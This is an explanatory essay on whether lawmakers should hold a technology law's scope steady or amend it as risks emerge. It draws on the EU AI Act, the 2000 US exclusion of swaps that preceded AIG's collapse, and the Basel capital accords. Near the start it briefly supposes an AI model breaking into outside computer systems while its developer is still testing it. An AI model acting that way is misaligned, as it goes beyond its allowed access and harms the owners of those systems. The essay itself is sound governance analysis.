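# Fixing the Scope of AI Rules to Start Enforcement, or Amending Them as Risks Emerge

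## What it means to fix or reopen the scope of a law

The scope of a law is the set of actors, products, activities and risks that its duties apply to. A legislature that regulates a new technology has to choose a scope early, and the technology keeps changing afterwards. The legislature can fix the scope, which means deciding not to change what the law covers for a period, so that guidance, compliance and enforcement can proceed. It can also reopen the law, which means amending the adopted text. Governments have faced this choice over financial derivatives, bank capital, personal data and online platforms, and now face it over artificial intelligence (AI).

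The current example is the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quoted a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, who said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Legal experts Soares interviewed were unsure whether regulators' powers cover an AI model that gets into outside computer systems while its developer is still testing it.

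### The parts of a law that can change separately

When legislators reopen a law, they rarely reopen all of it. They can change any one of its scope, duties, application dates or penalties without changing the others.

The AI Act's scope has layers. Its definition of an AI system is very wide, covering any machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, as Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*. Many of the heavier duties apply to narrower groups inside that definition. High-risk AI systems are those in a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, or in a regulated product. General-purpose AI models are those that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Scope can also depend on an event. Most duties in EU product law begin with placing on the market, which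 is when a company first makes a product available in the EU. Such a law can cover a company and its model but may not cover something the model does before release.

Duties are what the covered actors must do. Some are precise. For example, the maker of a chatbot must ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. Others are open-ended and state a goal, such as reducing serious risk, without listing the steps to reach it. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have open-ended duties on cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of human control.

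An application date is the day on which a duty in an adopted law becomes binding, often later than the day the law enters into force. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists several. The chatbot duty began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office began to enforce the rules for general-purpose models the same day. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments from the same summer, moved the rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. An amendment that moves an application date later is a postponement. Hiring software stayed within the scope of the Act, but its makers do not have to follow the high-risk rules until December 2027.

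People who want a law's duties to bind can object to postponing them, and so can people who find those duties excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and objects that legislators moved the dates but left the burden in place.

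Penalties are the fines, orders and market bans that back a law's duties. The Commission's case in autumn 2026 rested largely on them. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports its position that the AI Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks or face massive fines and even bans. A penalty deters little, though, if nobody expects a regulator to use it. The enforcement gap is the time between a law's adoption and the first use of its penalties. For general-purpose models under the AI Act, this gap is at least two years, because the AI Office's powers over them began two years after the Act entered into force.

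### Four ways a law changes without replacement

A legislature can repeal a law and start again, but most change happens in other ways. How long these take varies considerably between countries, so the figures below are rough.

Legislative amendment can alter any part of a law. In the EU, only the Commission can normally propose an amendment, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to it. This usually takes years. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expected the AI Act to be "difficult to amend", yet Parliament adopted the Omnibus in June 2026, less than two years after the Act entered into force. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that amendments pass faster when much of their effect is to delay a law's requirements. Some laws also contain a review clause, which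 requires a report on the law, or a proposal to revise it, by a set date but does not guarantee that the law will change.

Delegated power is authority that a law gives to a government, commission or agency to change parts of it without a new act of the legislature. The Commission has this power over the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Parliament and the Council can block such a change but cannot rewrite it. In principle the process takes months. The equivalent in the United States often takes years, and *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses the work of the administrative lawyer Thomas McGarity to explain why. Cost-benefit analyses, environmental assessments, executive oversight and the near certainty of a lawsuit have accumulated around agency rulemaking, so officials write rules with imagined litigation in mind or avoid writing them. McGarity calls this ossification. A president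 can act faster alone, but a successor can undo the result, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

Guidance and codes explain how to meet a duty. Regulators write most guidance, industry often helps to write codes, and standards bodies produce technical documents for engineers. Guidance takes weeks or months. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems must complete before switching a system on. It gave the public until 15 January 2027 to comment, and the duty starts on 2 December 2027. The draft came with a note on which organisations the duty covers, so guidance can settle a law's scope without formally changing the law. Technical standards take longer. Deckenbrunnen and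 colleagues report that the Commission had not yet adopted the standards that companies need to apply the AI Act sector by sector. Dickinson argues that guidance also reduces accountability, because agencies use it to escape the scrutiny of formal rulemaking.

Courts and regulators can change what a law covers through interpretation, without changing its words. A regulator can announce its reading of a term in a day. Courts have the final say, but they must wait for someone to bring a suitable case and can take decades. Dickinson's example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s that punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. Federal appeals courts disagreed for decades about whether that phrase covers a person who may use a system but uses it for a forbidden purpose, so for most of the law's life it was unclear whether it covered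 millions of ordinary computer users. The Supreme Court settled the point in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. It held by six votes to three that a police officer who searched a licence plate database for personal reasons, against his department's policy, had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to obtain the information. The majority feared that the government's reading could have made a criminal of anyone who used a pseudonym on Facebook in breach of its terms.

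### Why a legislature might fix the scope

Firms need stable rules before they spend money on compliance. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite studies and surveys in which regulatory uncertainty goes along with hesitation over investment, uneven readiness and fragmented risk management. Much of that uncertainty comes from abstract wording and missing standards, and leaving the text unchanged would not fix either problem. But Deckenbrunnen and colleagues add that the Omnibus extended the uncertainty to the legal framework itself. A company that expects another postponement has a good reason to wait, and one that prepared on time has paid for compliance work its competitors avoided.

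Regulators also need time. They usually request information first, then evaluate a product, then order changes, and only then fine or ban. Each step depends on the one before, and if the rules change midway, the regulator has to work out which version applies to which conduct. Some of the people most worried about AI ask for similar patience about changing the rules. The open letter that Uuk describes, from three civil society groups with members of the European Parliament and researchers, urged EU leaders to fully enforce the existing rules for advanced models, up to fines and market removal. Its main requests did not include amending those rules.

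The people a law binds have the strongest reason to take part when lawmakers reopen it. Dickinson takes this point from public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how interest groups shape government. A few large companies each gain or lose a great deal from a rule, while the public's interest is spread over millions of people who will not follow the negotiation, so the rule shifts toward what the companies will accept. Dickinson makes this argument about new statutes on technology, but it seems to apply at least as well to amendments, because by then the companies know what each duty costs them.

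The existing scope, together with older law, may already cover the new risk. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues similarly that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall within somebody's jurisdiction, whereas space travel and the early internet opened territory that no authority governed. It adds that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace extended too far.

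### Why a legislature might amend

Rules written early describe the technology of the time, and even well-informed people have forecast AI poorly. Kolt and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI "for several years at least". Earlier models had solved about 2% of them, but OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, solved more than 25%. A legal scope based on what models could do that autumn would have been out of date by the new year.

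The gap between a law and its subject also grows as people use the technology involved, and the law can end up covering too much or too little. Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for a narrow problem when few people owned a computer. Once nearly everyone used one, the same wording risked covering far too much. Copyright law had the opposite problem. Congress tried to draft the Copyright Act of 1976 so that it would not depend on any one technology, but home video recorders and then streaming still led to disputes that nobody had planned for. This suggests that broad drafting delays the gap but does not prevent it.

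Firms can design around a fixed definition. Suppose a law forbids lenders from using a named dataset in loan decisions. A lender can switch to another dataset that tracks the same characteristics, and applicants will notice no difference. The more precisely a law identifies its target, the easier this becomes, and the companies with the best lawyers will do it first. Enforcement can then have less and less effect on the market, even if the agency wins every case it brings.

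### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of why timing is so hard. People can avoid a technology's harm only if they know about it and can change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to justify changing it. By the time the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

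Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars quite easily, but no one could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but cities, jobs and supply chains depend on the car as it is. Collingridge used the term entrenchment for this problem, in which a developed technology is hard to change because many other things have to change with it.

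*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma: keep regulation flexible or get better at prediction. Collingridge had no faith in prediction. His 1980 book advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling complained in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, which also include keeping several technical options open and favouring many small units over a few very large ones.

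Croy found a problem with Collingridge's advice to keep technologies easy to correct. Doing so costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew that it would need monitoring. Croy's answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. People could say far more about the effects of the electric car in 1990 than anyone could about the petrol car in 1908.

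The same reasoning applies to laws, which become harder to change as companies, courts and regulators organize their work around them. Delegated powers and review clauses make a law easier to correct, but they also have drawbacks, some of which fall on companies because the rules they must follow become less stable. How much flexibility a law should have depends on how badly the legislature expects its first draft to fail.

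The pacing problem is often mentioned together with Collingridge's dilemma, but they are different. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the pacing problem as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and traces it to work by Gary Marchant and colleagues in 2011 and by Lyria Bennett Moses in 2007. Collingridge's dilemma comes from legislators' lack of knowledge, which passing laws faster would not fix, whereas the pacing problem comes from the years it takes to pass a law, however much legislators know. In biotechnology, Marchant's field, the capacity to process DNA grew so fast that regulators either applied outdated statutes or improvised with guidance documents. Guidance was the quickest way they had to change the law, and also the one with the least legislative control.

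### Rules and standards

A legislature can avoid some of this by leaving parts of the law unspecific. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, sets out the trade-off and distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule has its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards, when a court or agency judges what someone did. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, which Montana tried between 1995 and 1998, is a standard.

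Rules cost more to write than standards because someone has to work out the answers in advance. But they cost less to apply, since under a standard people and their lawyers have to guess what a judge will think, and the judge has to decide each case from scratch. Kaplow's main conclusion was that rules are worth the expense when the law will govern the same conduct many times, because the cost of writing them is spread across all those cases. Rapid technical change weakens the case for rules because a definition that lasts only two years will apply to fewer cases.

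Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), also separates how precise a law is from when it becomes that precise. The distinction is useful for thinking about scope, because a legislature can fix a simple scope or an elaborate one and attach either kind of duty to it.

An open-ended duty, which is a standard in Kaplow's sense, lets a law with a fixed scope cover new risks without amendment. That is why the Commission could argue in 2026 that the AI Act already covered loss of control. But even an open-ended duty has limits, and Kolt and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. They think this largely excludes the harms that worry them most, which spread unpredictably between connected systems. Someone will eventually have to decide whether a harm that nobody expected was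 reasonably foreseeable.

### Should law chase technology at all?

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that legal change in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general". He surveys reactions to the printing press, elevators, comic books and video games, and finds that wonder gave way to fear and then legislation each time. He argues that laws made out of fear work badly because legislators cannot gather the scattered knowledge they would need, large companies capture the process, officials enforce selectively, and the resulting rules become hard to change. The pressure to legislate is real, as members of one two-year US Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI.

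Dickinson's alternative is the general law of fraud, negligence, contract and product liability, which courts apply to new facts one dispute at a time. Innovation goes ahead by default, and the law responds once someone has suffered an injury. This partly supports fixing the scope of a law, but Dickinson objects to technology-specific statutes as such. Where a legislature has already passed one, leaving it unchanged preserves what Dickinson regards as the mistake, so the consistent advice would be to repeal it or make it more general.

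The weakness of relying on courts to adapt the law is that they can be slow. They took more than thirty years to settle the meaning of one phrase in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Dickinson blames the statute for that, with some justification, but the dispute also shows how long people can wait when courts do the adapting. Litigation after the fact also suits harms with an identifiable victim and a solvent defendant, and some harms from technology lack one or both.

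Writers on adaptive governance start with harms that happen too fast for a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues treat AI as a complex system, in which small faults can cascade through connected networks and capabilities can appear suddenly. In such a system, the case for strong intervention may weaken as evidence accumulates. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before the disease has spread and before anyone has complete information. They want regulators who can act early and at scale, rules that change in response to feedback while the goals stay constant, and risk thresholds that account for rare catastrophes.

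Dickinson, like Kolt and colleagues, distrusts fine-grained rules that try to anticipate everything and favours open-ended standards. They disagree about who should decide what a standard requires, and when. Dickinson would leave this to a judge after an injury, while Kolt and colleagues would give it to a well-resourced regulator beforehand. Which of them is right about AI depends mostly on how often serious harm will happen too quickly, or on too large a scale, for compensation to be adequate.

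Adaptive governance also has a gap, as its advocates admit. Kolt and colleagues compared four frameworks from the United States, China and the EU. All four included some mechanism for change, but none specified what information should trigger a change. A new president ended one of the four, the American executive order.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept legal certainty as the long-term aim but warn that "premature closure" would damage the learning that good rules require. In their model, legal pressure makes companies test and adjust their practices, authorities collect what the companies learn, and the Commission uses it to revise the law. This is an argument for keeping the law open to revision and also for enforcing it, because companies that face no pressure produce little evidence to learn from.

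### Three questions for every case

Legislators can reopen a law to add a new product while the old duties stay in force, so the public loses no existing protection during the negotiation. They can also suspend the old duties until they agree on new ones. The case for fixing the scope is much stronger against reopening that suspends existing duties.

An amendment may widen a law, narrow it or do some of each, but advocates of flexibility tend to picture only the change they want. A drafter can restrict the direction with a one-way amendment clause, which allows only changes that further the law's original purpose. The clause protects against lobbying, but it also makes an excessive duty, the error Dickinson worries about most, harder to remove.

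The speed at which a law's scope can change is best measured from the time a risk becomes visible to the day a duty about it binds someone, including any delay before the application date. A legislature that seldom amends its laws but has delegated power over their scope may respond faster than one that amends often. The pace of the technology matters just as much. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, training runs would use 64 to 125 times as much computing power by the end of an amendment process that takes three years.

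## Over-the-counter derivatives in the United States, 1998 to 2010: a market left out of scope

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of corn. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, where the contracts are standardized and a clearing house pays if one side defaults. Others are over-the-counter (OTC), meaning that two parties, usually a bank and its customer, agree the contract directly. The most common OTC derivative is the interest rate swap. A company with a floating-rate loan of $100 million might pay a bank a fixed 5% a year on that sum and receive the floating rate, which protects it from a rise in interest rates. The $100 million, called the notional amount, is used only to calculate the payments and never changes hands, so notional totals greatly overstate the money at risk.

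A credit default swap covers the risk that a borrower will not repay. The buyer pays the seller a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. On $10 million of bonds, a 1% fee costs the buyer $100,000 a year. If the borrower defaults and the bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the seller owes $6 million. The contract resembles insurance, but the buyer need not own the bonds. American insurance regulators did not treat these swaps as insurance, so a seller did not have to hold an insurer's reserves.

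### Why the regulator's jurisdiction mattered

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the federal agency that oversees futures, which are exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell at a later date for a price agreed today. Since 1974 the law had required any contract "in the character of" a future to trade on an exchange under CFTC regulation. A futures contract made anywhere else was illegal, and a court could refuse to enforce it. Swaps do much the same job as futures. According to *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, a background paper for Congress (Jickling, 2003), nobody foresaw the swap market in 1974, and the CFTC did not assert jurisdiction when banks built it in the 1980s. If the CFTC did so later, the losing side of a swap could argue that it owed nothing because the contract was void.

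In 1992 Congress gave the CFTC power to exempt contracts from the law, and in 1993 the CFTC tried to remove the doubt by exempting swaps that met four conditions. The parties had to be institutions or very wealthy individuals, negotiate terms individually, consider each other's creditworthiness, and avoid trading on anything like an exchange. Jickling judged that by 2000 financial swaps met only the first condition, because many had become standard products that traders bought and sold like any other.

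Credit default swaps and other derivatives on securities (mainly shares and bonds) faced a further legal risk. In the early 1980s, Congress had banned futures on most individual securities when it wrote into law a deal between the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets. If a court decided that a swap on a company's bonds was a future, the contract would be illegal, and the CFTC could not waive the ban.

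### From a request for comment to an exclusion

In May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, published a concept release, a document that asks for comments before an agency decides whether to propose rules. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) gave the market's growth since 1993 as the main reason for the review. Less experienced customers had entered, and several large losses had become public. The CFTC asked whether dealers should register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades, and whether swaps should go through clearing houses. It said that existing exemptions remained in force and that any new restriction would apply only to contracts made afterward.

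Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt objected the same day in their *Joint Statement* (1998), which expressed "grave concerns", questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and warned of legal uncertainty. They already knew of the dispute. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, an article by the government watchdog group POGO, describes records of an April meeting of officials on derivatives.

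Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, gave the fullest reasons that July in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. He argued that the CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were futures, so even asking whether to regulate them implied that many existing contracts might be illegal. He wanted Congress to decide, and he put the burden of proof on those who wanted regulation. He said most parties were sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves against fraud and each other's insolvency. He also warned that business was moving abroad, but his evidence was second-hand, such as a software company that "is said to have" chosen Britain.

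The three objectors had already sent Congress a bill that would temporarily stop the CFTC from making rules on swaps. Born opposed it in her testimony of 30 July (Born, 1998), warning that it would prevent the commission from taking action. By then she had promised to propose nothing until Congress returned the following year. Congress passed a moratorium anyway in October 1998. The law limited the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps until 30 March 1999 and froze the legal status of existing contracts, to protect the market while Congress studied the question. Existing duties stayed in force, but the CFTC could not add new ones for about five months.

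Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, and in September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. This turmoil could have strengthened Born's case. At a Senate hearing in 2000, Senator Richard Lugar recalled that he and his House counterpart had asked for a study of OTC derivatives because of the turmoil and because the CFTC seemed ready to regulate them on its own.

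The study came from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. Born had left by then, and her successor signed it. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), all four recommended excluding most financial derivatives between sophisticated parties from the CFTC's governing law. Their first reason was legal certainty, and this concern had some basis because one court had already found that certain oil contracts were futures. They also wanted to make possible the use of clearing houses, which spread the loss when a trader fails. The 1993 exemption did not cover swaps that went through a clearing house, so legal doubt was blocking this safeguard. They added that regulation might still become necessary and that they would keep watching the market.

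Congress followed most of this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. The House passed a version in October, but the Senate never voted on its own. According to Jickling's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* (2003), members introduced a new text on 14 December, Congress folded it into a large spending bill on 20 December, and it became law the next day.

The *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* barred the CFTC from regulating financial contracts on listed subjects, including "credit risk", if the parties were large or wealthy enough and did not trade on a conventional exchange. For these contracts, the CFTC lost the powers against fraud and manipulation that it had kept under the 1993 exemption. The SEC could still prosecute fraud in swaps based on securities, but the Act barred it from requiring, or even "suggesting", that anyone register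 such a swap, and from making reporting or record-keeping rules to prevent fraud.

Congress could have given existing contracts legal certainty and still left regulators the power to make rules for new ones. The Act had separate clauses that kept a contract enforceable even if it failed to meet the terms of an exemption, one for contracts between large or wealthy parties in general and one for swaps made by banks. Those clauses largely answered the fear that trillions of dollars of contracts might be void. Excluding swaps from regulation depended on the other claims that Summers and the Working Group made, that these parties could look after themselves and that rules would drive business abroad.

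### A larger market, and AIG

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which collects statistics from central banks, put the notional value of OTC contracts at about $72 trillion in mid-1998, $95 trillion at the end of 2000 and about $673 trillion in mid-2008. Credit default swaps grew much faster. Industry surveys put them below $1 trillion around the time of the Act, and the BIS, which began regular counts later, found $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 and about $57 trillion in mid-2008. Congress had therefore settled the scope of the rules when credit default swaps, the product that would matter most, were still perhaps 1% of the market. The Working Group had noted in 1999 that interest rate and currency contracts made up 98% of the market.

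American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, sold credit default swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. About $79 billion of these swaps covered securities built from mortgages, many of them subprime, meaning loans to borrowers with weak credit. AIG regarded the securities as very safe, charged small fees for the swaps, and set aside almost nothing for losses. The contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the securities lost value or if rating agencies cut AIG's credit rating, even if no borrower had defaulted.

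American house prices began to fall in 2006, and from the summer of 2007 banks demanded that cash. On 15 September 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the main rating agencies downgraded AIG, and the demands grew beyond what it could pay. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for a stake of almost 80%. Government commitments to AIG eventually reached about $182 billion. Part of the cash shortage came from a different business, in which AIG's insurance companies, which state regulators did supervise, lent out securities and put the cash they received into mortgage bonds.

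AIG's customers had protected themselves, as Summers had predicted, with terms that required AIG to post collateral. These terms protected each bank individually, but the collateral payments all came due at once and together brought down AIG.

### Did the exclusion cause the crisis?

In January 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to explain the crash, concluded that it was avoidable. The majority judged the 2000 Act a major turning point on the way to the crash. They argued that credit default swaps made investors more willing to buy bad mortgage securities and let banks create new products that multiplied bets on the same mortgages, and that AIG could sell the swaps without holding capital against them. Secrecy made things worse, and a month before Lehman failed, officials were still trying to find out who stood to lose from its derivatives.

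Several of those who blame the Act had a stake in whether it was at fault. Born sat on the commission and voted with the majority, and Born (2013) restated its finding that decades of deregulation had left the system fragile. Greenberger had worked on the 1998 release as an official, and Greenberger (2010), a paper for the commission, blames deregulated credit default swaps. Gensler headed the CFTC, which was asking Congress for more power, when he said in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Gensler, 2010) that derivatives played "a central role".

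Four of the ten commissioners dissented. In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas named ten essential causes, starting with cheap money from abroad that fed a credit bubble in the United States and Europe. They doubted that American deregulation could be the main explanation, because banks also failed in countries with stricter rules. In his *Dissenting Statement*, Wallison complained that the majority had assumed from the start that unregulated derivatives were to blame and had never effectively connected them to the crisis.

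The international comparison is a good argument against the view that the Act was the main cause, but it is weaker evidence about AIG. Hennessey and colleagues absolved only "non-credit derivatives", such as interest rate swaps, and they attributed AIG's failure partly to ineffective regulation and supervision. The two sides therefore agree more about credit default swaps than their conclusions suggest. Most of the very large market that the Act excluded did little harm, but one small part of it did a great deal.

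### Would CFTC rules have reached AIG's contracts?

AIG wrote most of its mortgage swaps in the few years before 2006. If the CFTC had finished its rules by about 2002, they could have covered those swaps even by applying only to new contracts.

Jurisdiction is the larger difficulty. AIG's contracts referred to particular securities, and the CFTC could not safely claim jurisdiction over swaps of that kind. Calling them futures would have made them illegal under the ban from the 1980s, and the CFTC could not exempt them from it. The SEC had a better claim, because it already regulated options on securities, but it was among the agencies that objected in 1998. AIG also ran the business largely from London and put many of its trades through a French bank that it owned. The CFTC acting alone would probably not have reached these contracts, and regulating them would have needed a new statute.

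The effect of regulation would also have depended on which rules applied. Central clearing would have done little, since a clearing house needs contracts that are standard and reliably priced, and AIG's were neither. Requirements to hold capital or to post cash from the first day would have made the business less profitable and perhaps much smaller. Compulsory reporting would have shown regulators how much of the risk one company had taken on.

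Someone would still have had to act on those reports. AIG already had a federal supervisor for the whole group because it owned a savings bank, but that supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, did not stop the swaps. The commission's majority found that other regulators also had ample power and chose not to use it.

Congress could instead have passed a law in 2000 that protected existing contracts and let the CFTC and SEC regulate new ones. Officials who saw credit default swaps grow many times over by 2004 would then have had the authority to respond, though they might not have used it, given what they believed at the time. Under the actual Act, they could not have responded without going back to Congress, and the Act had no review clause to bring the main exclusion back for debate. The Working Group had promised to watch the market, but it had few ways under the Act to deal with any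 problems it saw.

### Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress took 22 months after AIG's rescue to change the law. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, and its Title VII brought most of the market into scope. The CFTC received authority over swaps on interest rates, commodities and broad indexes, among others, and the SEC over swaps on single securities or loans. The SEC's share would have included most of AIG's mortgage contracts, which supports the view that those contracts were never a natural fit for the CFTC. The Treasury later exempted most foreign exchange swaps from the main requirements.

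Dealers now had to register, hold capital, collect collateral on swaps that did not go through a clearing house, and clear standard swaps, many of which they also had to trade on exchanges or similar platforms. All swaps had to be reported to a database open to regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress* explains that some traders had liked the secrecy of the old market because it hid large bets, but in the crisis that secrecy made banks afraid to lend to each other. Title VII also kept swaps enforceable when they broke one of its requirements, so the market could be regulated without losing legal certainty.

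Title VII gave the agencies 360 days, until July 2011, to write most of the rules. Neither agency met the deadline, and the CFTC issued temporary relief so that firms would not face duties without rules explaining them. The first dealers registered with the CFTC at the end of 2012, and compulsory clearing began in March 2013, 32 months after the Act and almost 15 years after Born's request for comment. Rules on collateral for uncleared swaps followed in late 2015 and took effect in stages until 2022. In 2012, a federal court threw out a CFTC rule limiting the size of traders' positions, and the agency did not adopt a replacement until 2020. Dickinson, following McGarity, blames this kind of litigation risk for slow rulemaking.

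The SEC took even longer. It did not require dealers in swaps on single securities to register until autumn 2021, more than 11 years after the Act and 13 years after AIG's rescue.

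## International bank capital rules since 1988: repeated amendment

While Congress was leaving swaps out of scope, bank regulators were rewriting the rules on how much capital a bank must have, and they have done so several times since. Capital is the money a bank's shareholders have put in, plus the profits the bank has kept. The bank never has to pay this money back, so capital absorbs losses first, and depositors and other lenders lose money only once it has run out.

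The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, central bank governors founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of a German bank, and it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. The Committee cannot make law, so its members agree on a text and undertake to apply it at home. This requires legislation in the EU, while in the United States the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can do it with delegated power.

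### What a capital requirement does

The rules give each kind of asset a risk weight, which is 100% for most company loans, and require capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. A bank that has lent 100 to companies therefore needs 8 of capital and can borrow the other 92. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders absorb the loss and 3 of capital remains.

Now suppose the bank sells the loans to a vehicle, a separate company that exists only to hold them. The vehicle pays by issuing 100 of bonds. Outside investors buy 10, which take the first losses. The bank buys the other 90, which get a top credit rating. If the rules give top-rated bonds a weight of 20%, the bank needs only 1.44 of capital (90 × 20% × 8%). It still bears every loss beyond the first 10, but needs less than a fifth of the capital it needed before. Regulatory arbitrage is the usual term for rearranging business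 so that a requirement falls by more than the risk does.

### The 1988 accord and the 1996 amendment

In the early 1980s a debt crisis in Latin America made supervisors worry that the big international banks had too little capital. Differences between national rules also let banks in lenient countries undercut the rest. The first Basel accord, of July 1988, addressed both problems with a minimum capital ratio of 8%. Many banks were below it, so the Basel Committee set an interim target of 7.25% for the end of 1990 and the full 8% for the end of 1992, as O'Reilly's *The Basel Accord* explains.

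The 1988 accord had only a handful of risk weights. A loan to the safest company needed as much capital as a loan to the riskiest, which gave banks a reason to sell their safe loans and keep the risky ones. Promises to lend for up to a year needed no capital, so banks wrote credit lines that lasted 364 days. They used such lines to back vehicles that bought long-term loans with short-term borrowing. *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that when these vehicles collapsed in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses.

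AIG also helped banks lower their capital requirements. At the end of 2007, it had sold about $379 billion of credit default swaps, far more than its mortgage swaps, to banks that mostly wanted this capital relief. Most of the buyers were European. Owning a French bank helped AIG do this, because a loan guaranteed by a bank had a risk weight of 20% instead of 100%.

The 1988 accord covered losses from borrowers who fail to pay but not from changes in market prices, which mattered more as banks traded more. After two rounds of consultation, the Committee published an amendment on market risk in January 1996, to take effect at the end of 1997. It let banks use their own models to calculate a capital requirement for the first time. These models estimated value at risk, such as the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Models based on a few calm years of prices produced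 requirements far below 8%, so banks held more loans in tradable form.

### Basel II and the 2007 crisis

The Committee proposed a replacement, Basel II, in June 1999 and agreed on it in June 2004. Basel II was meant to fix the crude weights by tying them to credit ratings or, at large banks with their supervisor's approval, to the banks' own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. The EU applied it from January 2007, and its most advanced methods from 2008.

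The new weights reduced required capital most for banks with safe-looking assets, and some of those banks paid out the difference to shareholders. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, received approval for its models in the summer of 2007 and announced a dividend increase of about 30% because it now had spare capital. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. Northern Rock ran out of funding before capital, so the new weights did not cause its collapse, but they did encourage it to hold less capital weeks beforehand.

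American regulators were slower because they disliked the results of a trial, which showed in 2005 that the minimum capital requirement would fall by 26% at the median participating bank. They argued over safeguards until December 2007, months after the crisis had begun, and the final rule took effect in April 2008. Banks then had to run the new calculations alongside the old ones until supervisors were satisfied. The first eight banks began using the new calculations officially in 2014.

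Large American banks therefore entered the crisis under the 1988 accord and its amendments, and Basel II as a whole cannot explain their losses. But one part of it may explain some of them. In 2001 the agencies adopted the Recourse Rule, which FinRegRag's *Yes, Risk-Based Capital Contributed to the Crisis, Can Be Gamed…* describes as an early version of Basel II's weights for securitized loans. The rule set the 20% weight used in the example above, and banks held large amounts of top-rated mortgage bonds in the years that followed.

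### Three more revisions after the crisis

In July 2009 the Committee made emergency changes that raised capital requirements for complex securitizations, off-balance-sheet vehicles and trading. Trading models now had to include a period of market stress. The Committee estimated that average requirements for trading would more than triple. The EU applied the changes after two and a half years and the United States after three and a half. Many banks cut back these businesses.

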